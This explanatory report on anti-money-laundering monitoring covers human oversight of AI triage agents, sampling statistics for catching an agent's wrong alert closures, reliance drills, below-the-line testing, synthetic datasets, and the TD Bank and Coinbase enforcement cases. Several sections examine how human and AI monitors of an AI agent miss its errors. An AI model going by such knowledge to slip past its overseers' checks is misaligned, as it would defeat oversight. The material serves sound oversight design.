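In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the FSB said that having a person oversee individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process in which they use generative AI, as firms did before the technology arrived.

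In AML, this would mean that one named person is responsible for the whole process of handling alerts. That person would decide which alerts the agent may close and which records it can read, and would have to know how often the agent is wrong. An analyst who approves closures one at a time cannot do this job, because a single closure seldom shows that the agent is failing on, say, every customer who sends invoices in Turkish.

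The Bank of England (2026) summarised three roundtables from late 2025 at which participants from regulated firms said agentic AI was challenging the concept of the human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. In June, members of a consortium of firms and specialists that advises the Bank and the FCA observed that human review is widely relied on but may not be practical everywhere, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). They suggested wargaming, in which a firm simulates bad outcomes and sees how its systems respond to unexpected data. Firms save money when regulators expect less review, so their opinion deserves some caution, but the regulators, who make no such saving, reached a similar conclusion.

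*Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reports that the FSB's final guidance in October called for more intensive oversight in higher-risk uses. Under the guidance, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents do not reason like humans. A manager who has seen a new analyst handle fifty files well can reasonably trust that person with the next one, but an agent with the same record may fail on a file that any analyst would find easy.

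Making someone responsible for the process does not by itself uncover mistakes. That person still needs to know how many alerts the agent closes wrongly, and people have to read some of the closed alerts to find out.

### When an agent closes the alerts

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes three roles for human overseers. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and handles exceptions, and a person over the loop sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance. A triage agent takes analysts out of the loop for most alerts, because they see only the ones it escalates and a sample of the ones it closes.

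Suppose the invented bank installs an agent that closes 8,000 of its 10,000 monthly alerts, 40 of them wrongly, and passes the rest to analysts.

| Agent's decision | Worth reporting | Not worth reporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 40 | 7,960 | 8,000 |
| Passed to analysts | 360 | 1,640 | 2,000 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The agent is right about 99.5% of the alerts it closes, and a supplier would probably advertise that figure. But the 40 wrong closures are a tenth of everything the bank would otherwise have reported. Recall falls from 40% to 36%. (This assumes, as before, that analysts judge every alert in front of them correctly. Real analysts close some alerts wrongly too, so a bank should check a sample of their closures before the agent arrives, to have something to compare it with.)

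The bank checks 5% of the agent's closures, or 400 a month, chosen at random. On average this sample contains 2 of the 40 errors. Checkers at this bank recognise 60% of the errors they see, so each error has a 3% chance (5% × 60%) of being sampled and recognised. The chance that all 40 are missed is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%. In three or four months of a typical year, the check will find no errors.

The bank can improve these odds by checking more closures or by checking them better.

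| Closures checked | Hours | Chance of finding no error, if checkers recognise 30% | If they recognise 60% | If they recognise 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 55% | 30% | 16% |
| 800 | 400 | 30% | 8% | 2% |
| 1,600 | 800 | 8% | under 1% | under 0.1% |

Doubling recognition from 30% to 60% helps exactly as much as doubling the sample, and it saves 200 hours a month.

A month in which checkers find no errors is weak evidence that the agent is making few. If the agent wrongly closed 100 reportable alerts a month instead of 40, the standard check would still find none of them about 5% of the time. The bank should therefore pool its results over several months. At 40 wrong closures a month, checkers would find about 14 in a year. Dividing 14 by the 3% chance of catching each one gives an estimate of about 470, close to the true total of 480. A bank that assumed its checkers noticed every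 error would instead divide by 5%, the chance that a wrong closure is checked at all, and get 280.

Each error that reviewers find can also lead them to others, because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes. If it closed an alert because of a relationship manager's reassuring note, it has probably closed others for the same reason. The bank can search all 8,000 closures for similar notes and have analysts reopen those files. Human errors are usually more scattered, so finding one helps less in finding the rest.

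### Testing the reviewers and helping them

The estimate of 470 depends on knowing that checkers recognise 60% of errors, a rate that can't be measured from ordinary work but can be measured with planted cases. A tester takes old files that led to reports, changes the identifying details, adds a plausible closing note from the agent, and mixes them with the real closures. If the checkers catch 18 of 30, their recognition rate is 60%, with a range of roughly 40% to 77%. After four months, with 72 of 120 caught, the range narrows to about 51% to 69%. Reviewing 30 planted cases a month takes 15 hours, plus the tester's time to prepare them.

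Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose this kind of exercise for organisations in general and use healthcare as an example. They argue that it should become standard practice, but they did not run a trial, so their paper does not show how much drills improve attention. The exercise is useful as a measurement even if it improves nothing. Planted cases make errors far more common, 32 in 430 instead of 2 in 400, which may keep checkers more alert than usual. A bank that wants its measured rate to remain accurate should therefore keep planting cases all year. Someone outside the team must hold the list of planted cases and stop any of them from becoming a real SAR.

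Hiding the AI's answer from reviewers removes one source of bias. In the usual version, people decide first and then see the answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) tested this and looked at the cases in which the AI disagreed with a person's first choice. When the AI was wrong, people switched to its answer about a third of the time. When it was right, they switched only about half the time, and people with experience of AI switched slightly less often than people without it (47.1% against 51.0%). Deciding first leaves a record of what people originally thought, but it evidently does not protect them from being swayed by a wrong answer they see afterwards.

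A bank checking closed alerts can go further by never showing the checker the agent's decision. The checker receives the original alert and the customer's file with no trace of the agent's work, and the software later compares the two decisions. The bank should mix in some alerts that the agent escalated, or checkers will soon realise that every file is a closure. Each review takes the full half hour, longer than a rushed check of the agent's note. The 200 hours in the table already include this time for 400 files.

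In a blind second review, another person checks the case without seeing the agent's decision or the first checker's. If two checkers each recognise 60% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will catch 84%. In practice their mistakes will overlap, because some laundering is hard for everyone to see. Even at 84%, reviewing closures twice finds fewer errors than reviewing twice as many once. In the same 200 hours, checkers could review 200 closures twice and uncover 0.84 errors on average, or review 400 once and uncover 1.2. Second review is better kept for measuring how consistent checkers are and for the few cases where a mistake would be very serious.

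Some banks will want another AI system to do the second review. The Financial Stability Board draft allows for AI that helps people monitor other AI, which may become necessary as agents multiply. Devin warns in *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* that one AI system monitoring another may reproduce its failures. If both systems rely on similar language models, the same reassuring note may mislead both. The planted cases used to test human checkers can also test the second system, and would expose a shared weakness if the tester included a case that targets it.

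Tracking how often reviewers disagree with the system takes little effort, and the FSB draft recommends it as a way to detect rubber-stamping. It works badly on closed alerts, though. A good checker at the invented bank who reviews 40 closures a month should find a real error about once every eight months, so a checker who never disagrees looks the same as a careful one. Disagreement rates on closed alerts become informative only when the sample includes planted cases. Tracking works better on the 2,000 alerts that the agent escalates. Since 1,640 of them are not worth reporting, an analyst who files a report on nearly all of them is clearly following the agent.

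The bank can also sample more heavily where errors are likely or serious. Suppose 1,000 of the 8,000 closures involve newly opened business accounts or payments abroad, and 24 of the 40 errors are among them. If checkers take 300 of their 400 files from this group and 100 from the other 7,000, the sample will contain more than seven errors on average instead of two. The chance of recognising none falls from 30% to under 1%, with no extra hours. If the group turns out to be no worse than the rest, checkers can still expect the sample to contain two errors, the same as in a plain random sample. They still need to sample the other 7,000, where each error they recognise represents many more that nobody saw.

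Some alerts should need an analyst's approval before the agent closes them, rather than being left to sampling. The FSB's triggers could require this for any alert on a customer the police have asked about, for example, or one whose previous alert led to a report. If 200 alerts a month meet such conditions, reviewing them in full takes 100 hours, and the reviewer can stop a mistake before it takes effect.

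## Estimating how much laundering the model misses

Human reviewers can correct only the decisions they see. Better checking at the invented bank might recover most of the 40 reportable alerts that the triage agent wrongly closes each month, but the 600 launderers who never triggered an alert would remain undetected. To estimate their number, the bank has to look for laundering in activity that its system did not flag.

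### Why recall is hidden

Card companies learn about most fraud quickly because customers complain about purchases they did not make. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with laundering, which produces no such feedback. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) points out that laundering has no direct victim, so it can go undetected for longer than card fraud. Money mules are a partial exception because the victim of a scam often reports the account that received the money. A bank can then check whether its system had already flagged that account.

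For most other laundering, banks use their own suspicions in place of outcomes. *Self-Organising Map Based Framework for Investigating Accounts Suspected of Money Laundering* used data from the Norwegian bank DNB, which labelled a transaction as suspicious if its compliance team had investigated it thoroughly. The bank reported most of these cases, but the data did not show which ones were laundering. A model that scores well on these labels is good at predicting what DNB's investigators find suspicious.

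Banks rarely learn what happened to their reports, according to *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), and official investigations can take months. By then the bank may have changed the model that raised the alert.

Even perfect feedback on every SAR would leave out the customers nobody examined. This gap can grow when a bank retrains its model on its own past alerts. Suppose 50 launderers at the invented bank use newly opened courier firms, and the system flags five of them. The bank labels those five as suspicious and the other 45 as honest, although all 50 behaved alike. The retrained model then gives such firms lower scores and may flag only three the following year. Precision could rise over the same period, so the monthly figures would not show the problem.

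National estimates do not measure how much laundering a bank's model misses. *AMLgentex* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that AML efforts succeed as little as 0.2% of the time, and the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* cites Europol's figure that countries intercept and recover less than 2% of illicit funds. Such figures depend on police, courts and foreign governments as well as banks, so the money may disappear even if a bank flags the launderer on the first day.

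### Below-the-line testing, step by step

In below-the-line testing, analysts review a sample of customers who scored under the threshold, and the bank scales up the results to estimate how much laundering the model missed. The tester chooses a period, such as September, and lists every customer who had no alert in it. The tester then divides the list by score into groups, called strata, because launderers are probably more common just under the threshold than far below it. In a single random sample, nearly all the customers reviewed would have very low scores.

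Within each group, the tester must choose customers at random. If analysts pick the accounts that look interesting, they may find more launderers, but the bank can't use the result to estimate how many there are in the whole group. Analysts then give each customer the same half-hour review that an alert gets. They don't see the model's score, because a low score might persuade them that there is nothing to find.

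The invented bank puts the 20,000 customers just under the threshold in one group and the other 970,000 in another. The first calculations assume that reviewers judge every customer correctly.

| Group | Customers | Reviewed | Launderers found | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under the threshold | 20,000 | 1,000 | 15 | 300 |
| Everyone else without an alert | 970,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 1,455 |

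The estimated number of launderers in each group is N × x / n, where N is the number of customers in the group, n is the number reviewed and x is the number of launderers found. In the group just under the threshold, reviewers found 15 launderers among 1,000 of the 20,000 customers, so the estimate is 20,000 × 15 / 1,000 = 300. The stratified estimate for the whole bank is the sum of the group estimates.

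Another sample of 1,000 would probably have contained a different number of launderers. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample. With p as the share found, here 1.5%, it is

N × √( p × (1 − p) / n ) = 20,000 × √( 0.015 × 0.985 / 1,000 ) ≈ 77

The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 150 to 450 missed launderers. This formula is only approximate when the count is as low as 15, and an exact calculation gives about 170 to 490. *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022), a Delft master's thesis written with Rabobank, compares several methods of calculating such ranges.

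The formula doesn't work for the larger group. The 2,000 reviews found no launderers, so the estimate of p and its standard error are both zero, as though it were certain that none of the 970,000 customers launder money. The rule of three gives an upper limit instead. If a share p of the group are launderers, the chance that n random customers include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 2,000 reviews the limit is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which is 1,455 of the 970,000 customers.

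The system flagged 400 launderers in the month. Taking the estimate of 300 as given, recall is 57% (400 out of 700) if the larger group contains no launderers, and 19% (400 out of 2,155) if it contains 1,455. Allowing for the uncertainty in the 300 as well would widen the range to roughly 17% to 73%.

This range is wide for 3,000 manual reviews, which take 1,500 hours, but the simple random sample in the board's one-page report took 2,500 hours to produce a range about as wide. That sample found only three launderers, while the stratified test gives the bank 15 missed cases to study.

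In this example, the system actually misses 600 launderers, though the bank doesn't know this. About 300 of them must therefore be in the larger group, and a sample of 2,000 from that group would include none of them about 54% of the time. If the analysts had found one, that person would have represented 485 customers and raised the estimate from 300 to 785. A board that sees this estimate every year should therefore expect large jumps from one year to the next.

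More reviews bring the upper limit down, slowly.

| Reviews in the larger group, finding no launderers | Hours | Upper limit on launderers there | Lowest recall, with 300 missed just under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,455 | 19% |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 582 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 291 | 40% |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 146 | 47% |

The third row takes as much work as reviewing a whole month's alerts. The invented bank would probably not get that result anyway, because 10,000 reviews would uncover about three of the 300 launderers.

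Dividing the larger group again, using something other than the score, is usually cheaper. The bank already knows that its system is weak on newly opened business accounts. Suppose the larger group includes 10,000 of these, with 100 of the 300 hidden launderers among them. Reviewing 500 of them would uncover five launderers on average, while 500 reviews spread across all 970,000 customers would probably uncover none. Investigators can suggest other groups, such as customers who trade in goods the system has no data on.

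### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers misjudge some customers. If they recognise only 60% of the launderers they see, and they found 15, there are an estimated 25 in the sample and 500 in the group. The rule-of-three limit for the larger group also rises, from 1,455 to 2,425, and the lowest recall falls from 19% to 12%. The bank can measure this recognition rate with planted cases and correct for it.

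False suspicions distort the estimate more. If reviewers wrongly suspected 1% of the honest customers in the sample of 2,000, they would report about 20 launderers, and the bank would calculate that it was missing 9,700 in that group alone. A second reviewer should therefore check every suspected case blind, especially those far below the threshold, where each case counts for hundreds of customers.

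The result is still an estimate of what the bank's own analysts would report. If none of them can recognise a scheme, below-the-line testing will not reveal it, however many customers they review.

### What the results are for

The bank has to consider a SAR for each launderer the test finds. It can also search for other customers with the same pattern, and add the reviewed customers to the model's training data, which otherwise come almost entirely from past alerts. The results also show whether the threshold is in the right place. Vis describes a bisection strategy for finding a suitable threshold with few reviews. Analysts first sample transactions below a threshold in the middle of the possible range. If they find too many unusual ones, the next test uses a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. Each test halves the remaining range, so five tests are enough to choose among 20 levels.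 Of the five strategies Vis compared on artificial data, bisection needed the fewest reviews and came close to the right threshold.

From 2011 to 2014, U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts its monitoring system could raise, according to a 2018 FinCEN penalty assessment. Testing indicated that the caps left large numbers of suspicious transactions unexamined, but the bank kept the caps and ended the tests. When it announced the penalty, FinCEN said the bank's AML staff had warned managers about the practice. According to the US Department of Justice, the bank employed only 32 AML investigators even when it had more than $340 billion in assets.

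Ncontracts, a company that sells compliance software, reports that between 30% and 80% of the transactions reviewed in U.S. Bank's tests would have required a SAR. At many banks, fewer than one in ten alerts above the threshold is worth reporting. A bank with a rate like U.S. Bank's doesn't need careful statistics, because almost any sample would show that the limit was in the wrong place.

### Planting laundering patterns

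Testers can avoid the problem of unknown outcomes by simulating laundering. They add artificial accounts and payments to a copy of the bank's data, run the monitoring system on it, and count how many of the planted schemes raise an alert. These schemes test the monitoring system, unlike the planted cases used to test human reviewers.

The method is most informative when testers vary one pattern gradually. They might first move £90,000 through three accounts in a day, then through ten accounts in a week, then through thirty in two months. If the system catches only the first version, the bank learns roughly where its detection stops working. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* uses a simulator called AMLSim for similar stress tests, in which researchers can remove a laundering pattern or weaken one of its signs to see how the results change.

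An overall percentage from such a test is a poor estimate of the bank's recall, because it depends on the mix of patterns the testers plant. Suppose a system catches 90% of smurfing schemes and 10% of schemes that use false invoices. It will catch 50% of the planted schemes if testers plant equal numbers of each, but only 18% of real ones if nine in ten use false invoices and the rest are smurfing. Nobody knows the real mix, so a bank should report the result for each pattern separately.

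### Artificial payment systems

Researchers have extended this idea to whole artificial economies, mainly because banks cannot publish their customers' transactions. Altman and colleagues built AMLworld at IBM. Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues created SynthAML from the records of the Danish bank Spar Nord (*A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, 2023). Östman and colleagues, who mostly work at Handelsbanken and Swedbank, built AMLGentex. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which tests new technology for central banks, ran *Project Aurora* and then, jointly with the Bank of England, Hertha.

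| Project | Artificial data | Laundering in the data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLworld | Six datasets, the largest with up to 180 million transactions | One transaction in 1,750 in the largest low-laundering set | Best F1 score about 66% where laundering was more common, 37% where it was rarer |
| SynthAML | 20,000 alerts and 16 million transactions | About 17% of alerts reported | Models trained on it worked on real alerts, but less well than models trained on real data |
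| AMLGentex | 100,000 accounts at 12 institutions over 16 weeks | 1,850 accounts | Models did worse with fewer labels and when launderers changed patterns |
| Aurora | Two months of payments at 29 institutions in six countries | Planted schemes, some across borders | Shared analysis found up to three times as much laundering in complex schemes |
| Hertha | 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions over a year | 2,000 schemes of ten types | Banks working alone found 44% of illicit accounts |

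AMLworld simulates people, companies and banks that pay wages, buy supplies and collect interest. Some of the people earn money from crimes such as smuggling and extortion, and launder it through eight set patterns or through ordinary spending, such as paying employees. The software tracks criminal money through every later payment, so the labels are complete.

Altman and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The invented bank, with 4% precision and 40% recall, would have an F1 score of 7%. An F1 score of 37% could mean that precision and recall are both 37%, or that precision is 90% and recall only 23%. A bank that sees this score in a supplier's brochure therefore still has to ask for the recall.

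Their results also show how poorly a model can transfer between datasets. They trained two boosting models and a network model on the small dataset with more laundering, and all three scored almost zero on the small dataset with less. Between the medium-sized datasets, however, the same approach worked better than training directly on the dataset with less laundering, with a best F1 of 37% against 28%.

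To show that AMLworld is realistic, Altman and colleagues compare it with six months of data from a large Italian bank. Two of the planted patterns account for about one transaction in 21,000 in both the simulation and the bank's data. But the Italian figure includes only the schemes that researchers detected, while the AMLworld figure includes every scheme that was planted. If the researchers missed half, real laundering of this kind is twice as common as in the simulation.

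To build SynthAML, Jensen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 20,000 real alerts on private customers and used it to generate artificial ones, each labelled as reported or dismissed. They then tested whether models could tell the two apart, using a score that equals the chance of ranking a random reported alert above a random dismissed one. Random guessing would score 50%. Logistic regression scored 64% on real alerts after training on the artificial data, and 75% after training on real data. Gradient boosting scored 63% and 76%.

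Jensen and colleagues trained six models on SynthAML's artificial data, and the models ranked in the same order on artificial and real test alerts. SynthAML may therefore help a bank choose between models, but the bank cannot use it to measure recall, because it includes only customers with at least one alert. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the alternative would be to include customers without labels.

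Östman and colleagues had no real laundering to copy, so they adjusted the AMLGentex simulation towards a false-positive rate of 98% for a simple decision tree, in line with published figures for rule-based systems. Detection rates measured on this data partly reflect how difficult the researchers chose to make it. Comparisons within the simulation are more useful. When they hid some of the labels, every kind of model did worse, and the network models that performed best overall declined the most. A bank that buys a network model without improving its labels may therefore see little of the advertised benefit.

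### How far planted patterns can be trusted

High scores on artificial data are common. *AMLNet* (2025) reports 97% recall and 84% precision on about 1.1 million transactions, but the same team designed both the simulated laundering and the system for detecting it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TransXion* that the laundering planted in most public datasets follows a few fixed templates, which models learn to recognise. They made a dataset with more varied schemes, also called TransXion, and ran the same network model on it and several others. They measured average precision, which summarises the share of alerts that are correct as the alert threshold falls and the model catches more of the laundering. The model scored 0.99 on SAML-D, 0.64 on AMLworld and 0.29 on TransXion.

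TransXion is deliberately difficult, so the low score on it doesn't measure real recall any better than the 0.99 does. But TransXion also reports a fairer test, which kept AMLworld's ordinary transactions and altered only the laundering to make it less conspicuous. The model's score fell from 0.64 to 0.51, and to 0.43 with another version of the alterations. The model had evidently relied on features of the original templates.

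Nahimana and Gaba also used SAML-D, and their best single model scored only 0.047 on it by a nearly identical measure. Their model used a list of measurements for each account, whereas Chen and colleagues' model could use the network of payments directly. When scores on the same dataset range from 0.05 to 0.99, a board can learn almost nothing about its own system from a single score on artificial data.

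Hertha tested the detection of new patterns more directly, by training models on seven types of scheme and withholding three. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it scored highest, and about 1% of accounts were illicit. Banks using their own data found 52% of the illicit accounts in the known types but only 33% in the withheld ones. Average precision was around 90% for some types and 1% for others.

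The drop from 52% to 33% is probably smaller than it would be with real new methods. Experts devised the withheld schemes at the same time as the others, from the same reports and academic work. A launderer may use a method that none of them thought of, and planted patterns can't measure recall on such methods. Hertha also left out business accounts, which many schemes depend on.

Its results also look too good. The models flagged about as many accounts as were illicit, so roughly 44% of the banks' alerts were correct, compared with perhaps 5% at many real banks. The BIS report calls the results successful but says that getting similar results in practice would depend on high-quality training data, among other conditions.

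Real cases avoid some of these problems. *AMLBench* (2026) tests an AI agent on real cryptocurrency incidents, such as thefts from exchanges, in which researchers have marked the related transfers. The agent's searches retrieved about 85% of those transfers on average, but it did not always identify them as related. In the BadgerDAO case, it retrieved all 189 but included only one in its answer. Banks can similarly test a new model on old laundering cases, provided those cases were not in its training data. But somebody had to discover all these cases first, so they too leave out methods that nobody has noticed.

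### A second model in parallel

A second model can find some of those. The bank runs it on the same customers as the main system, and analysts examine the customers that only the second model flags. In the earlier comparison at the invented bank, analysts found 40 reportable customers whom only the logistic regression had flagged. The bank therefore knows, without any statistical assumptions, that the main system missed those 40.

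The overlap between two systems can be used to estimate the total number of launderers, including those both missed. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the two catches are independent, the total is about the first catch times the second, divided by the number of fish in both. The main system caught 400 launderers and the logistic regression caught 320, including 280 of the same people. If the two systems' detections were independent, there would be about 457 launderers in all (400 × 320 / 280).

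The true figure is 1,000. The estimate is far too low because the two models are not independent. Both learned from the bank's past reports and use the same measurements, so a launderer who escapes one will probably escape the other. A bank that relied on this method would conclude that its recall was 88% when it was actually 40%. The calculation is still useful as a rough minimum, particularly when the second model works very differently.

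Anomaly detectors do not learn from past reports and so do not inherit their gaps, but they may still find little. In Hertha, an anomaly detector working on payment-system data found only 5% of the accounts in the withheld types, while a supervised model found 31%. Between 92% and 95% of the anomaly detector's alerts were false.

Adding a different kind of data can help more. Hertha gave a separate model to a payment system operator, which sees transfers between all the banks but knows little about their customers. That model alone found fewer illicit accounts than the banks did (39% against 44%). When the banks used its scores in their own models, they found 12% more illicit accounts overall and 26% more in the withheld types. Aurora reported larger gains, including up to 80% fewer false positives, but it compared shared analysis with the rule-based systems of separate banks. Because both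 the method and the data differed, the comparison doesn't show how much sharing contributed.

The old rules are the easiest second system to set up because most banks already have them. On Nahimana and Gaba's artificial data, a set of rules caught 525 laundering transactions and their best model caught 64, so the model missed at least 461 of the transactions that the rules caught. But the rules raised about 150,000 alerts, more than any bank could read. Analysts could instead read a random sample of the alerts that only the rules raised and scale up the result, as in below-the-line testing.

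### What law enforcement could add

Police and prosecutors know about some launderers whom the bank never suspected. FinCEN notes in its April 2026 proposal that Congress wanted more routine feedback between financial firms, regulators and law enforcement when it reformed AML law in January 2021. Most discussion of feedback concerns the reports that banks file. If the authorities told the invented bank which of its reports had helped an investigation, it could write better reports and train its model on stronger evidence than suspicion, but it would still learn nothing about the customers it did not report.

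To measure recall, the bank needs cases that were identified outside its own monitoring. Suppose that in one year the police tell it about 60 customers they identified as launderers through seized phones, informants or other banks' reports. The bank checks its records and finds that its system had flagged 18 of them before the police made contact. That suggests a recall of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 43%. This interval is narrower than the one from 3,000 below-the-line reviews, and checking 60 names takes very little time.

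The bank must leave out cases that its own reports started, because it flagged all of them by definition. Adding 20 such cases would raise the figure to 38 out of 80, or 48%, even though the system had not improved.

Police cases also overrepresent launderers who use careless methods or belong to gangs already under investigation, while professional launderers for the rich may hardly appear. If careless launderers are also easier for a model to flag, the 30% is too high. Cases also take months or years to reach the bank, so many will concern an older version of the system. The bank can run the old transactions through the current model, as long as it excludes customers whose cases it used to train that model.

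Sharing a list of names also faces legal obstacles, because it could reveal a live investigation or tip off a suspect. The BIS Innovation Hub warns about tipping off and customers' privacy in its plans for sharing feedback between banks and payment systems. A financial intelligence unit could avoid much of the risk by sending names only from closed cases, once a year, to a few cleared staff at each bank. The staff would report how many customers were on the list and how many of those the system had flagged in time. A supervisor with these numbers from every large bank could compare the banks' recall on the same kind of case, which no bank can do alone.

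## Detecting drift and missing data in a running system

Estimates of recall take months to produce, but a monitoring system can fail overnight. A software update may cut off the data on cash deposits, or launderers may move to a payment app that the model wasn't trained on. Between estimates, a bank has to rely on quicker checks of the data going into the system and the alerts coming out.

### Checking that the payments arrive

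Checks on data coverage come first, because even a sound model cannot flag payments it never receives. Missing data is also easy to overlook, because most models treat a missing payment as no activity. The customer's score then falls, and nobody complains about having fewer alerts to read.

Banks check coverage through reconciliation, which compares the payments in the source systems that process them with the payments that reach the monitoring system. They should compare the number, total value and type of payments, because each comparison catches faults that the others miss. One day at the invented bank might look like this.

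| Payment type | Number in source systems | Number in monitoring | Value in source systems | Value in monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | £60m | £60m |
| Domestic transfers | 400,000 | 400,700 | £240m | £243.5m |
| International transfers | 10,000 | 9,300 | £50m | £46.5m |
| Cash deposits | 40,000 | 40,000 | £20m | £14m |
| Cheques | 50,000 | 0 | £30m | £0 |
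| Total | 2,000,000 | 1,950,000 | £400m | £364m |

No cheques arrived, which a manager could miss by looking only at the overall figure of 97.5% of payments received. Every cash deposit arrived, but £6 million of their value was missing because the transfer software cuts off large amounts. In addition, 700 international transfers arrived labelled as domestic. The combined number and value of domestic and international transfers are still correct, so only the comparison by type reveals the mistake.

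The list of payment types should come from the bank's ledger or product list. If nobody ever connected cheques to the monitoring system, that system's list of feeds won't include them, and a reconciliation based on it won't show that cheques are missing.

Regulators outside the United States also call for checks like those in New York's Part 504. In Australia, AUSTRAC's *Transaction monitoring* guidance tells firms to confirm that monitoring uses complete data and that system changes do not disrupt it. The more detailed *Transaction Monitoring* guidance from the United Arab Emirates' central bank (CBUAE) asks firms to document every data source, name someone responsible for its quality, and reconcile the transaction codes in the two sets of systems. It expects data testing at least every 12 to 18 months. That interval may suit a thorough review, but a bank should find out sooner if a feed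 has stopped, and software can compare totals every day.

A payment record can also have gaps, such as a blank country field. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) describes several remedies, including filling the gap with an average value or treating "missing" as a separate category. The second is safer in a running AML system, because if the software fills every blank with an ordinary value, data from a broken feed will look like normal customer activity.

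### TD Bank and the payments nobody monitored

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to fail to maintain a proper AML programme. It agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties, according to the US Department of Justice's case summary, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* FinCEN imposed a separate $1.3 billion penalty. The bank used about 40 fixed detection rules, but an AI model would have been equally unable to flag payments it never received.

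According to the US Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, the bank's automated system left 92% of transactions by number, and 74% by value, unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. The more than 14.6 billion unmonitored transactions, worth over $18.3 trillion, carried a mix of lower and higher risks. These figures imply that unmonitored transactions averaged about $1,250 and monitored ones about $5,000. A coverage report based only on value would therefore have understated the share of transactions the bank was missing.

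The gap included all domestic automated clearing house (ACH) transfers, which carry wages and bill payments between American banks, as well as most cheques and transfers between the bank's own accounts. The gap was mainly deliberate. The bank started limiting what it screened as early as 2008 and never systematically reviewed those decisions. Staff proposed monitoring domestic ACH in 2012, but an executive refused, and further attempts in 2019 and 2020 also failed.

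FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes how the gap persisted despite internal checks, although TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the rest. An internal assessment in 2017 correctly reported that nobody was monitoring domestic ACH. Later assessments reported that the system covered ACH, but it covered only international ACH, a small part of the total. Nobody had tested which types of transaction reached the system.

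In 2023 the bank compared its old system with a planned replacement. According to FinCEN, one presentation showed that the new system would cover $220 billion more in transactions each month. Between August 2023 and February 2024, executives saw at least four presentations on the difference, but they added no temporary controls and did not tell regulators. The bank also found that 7.31% of outgoing international wires in June 2023 had "US" in the country field instead of the real destination. It thought the error might be ten years old.

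Payments can also reach the system with no realistic chance of raising an alert. In 2020 TD Bank added Zelle, a person-to-person payment service, to two existing rules. These raised alerts only when a personal customer received $10,000 or sent $9,000 within five days, but the bank capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 over 30 days. The US Department of Justice concluded that the rules covered activity that effectively could not happen. A manager could still have accurately listed Zelle as monitored, because the rules included it. A bank should therefore send test payments of each type through a copy of its system and confirm that suspicious ones can raise an alert.

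Reconciliation should also cover customer records, to find customers who have no risk score. According to FinCEN, TD Bank's staff reported in 2019 that 1.6 million customers had never received one. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk, but a committee of executives recommended against fixing the problem for that group.

A coding mistake can cause similar damage at a firm that intends to monitor everything. In November 2025 the Central Bank of Ireland fined Coinbase Europe, a cryptocurrency firm, €21.5 million. Its announcement, *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025), reports that faulty settings left more than 30 million transactions without proper monitoring over 12 months. These made up about 31% of the firm's transactions in that period and were worth over €176 billion.

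Coinbase said that three coding errors had stopped five of its 21 detection rules from fully screening all transactions, according to Insurance Journal's *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures* (2025). It said it fixed the errors within two to three weeks of finding them. Checking the affected transactions afterwards took almost three years and led to 2,708 late reports. If the payments reached the system but some rules skipped them, comparing totals would not have exposed the fault, so a firm also has to count the payments that each rule checks or that go into each of a model's measurements.

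### Three kinds of change

Even when the system receives every payment record, the data or the launderers may change. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies on monitoring machine learning systems. It distinguishes drift in a model's inputs, drift in its predictions, and "concept drift", a change in the link between the inputs and the outcome. In AML it also helps to ask who or what has changed.

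Changed inputs are the easiest to detect, because a bank can compare this month's payments with last year's without knowing who is a launderer. Many of these changes have ordinary causes, such as shops taking less cash or wages rising. Nahimana and Gaba list farming cycles, remittance seasons and public holidays among the causes in Rwanda, and treat drift as continuous rather than exceptional. Broken data can look similar. If recorded cash deposits fall by 10%, the cause might be a bank holiday, branch closures or a faulty feed. The bank can't tell which from the statistics alone, but it can at least identify a faulty feed through reconciliation.

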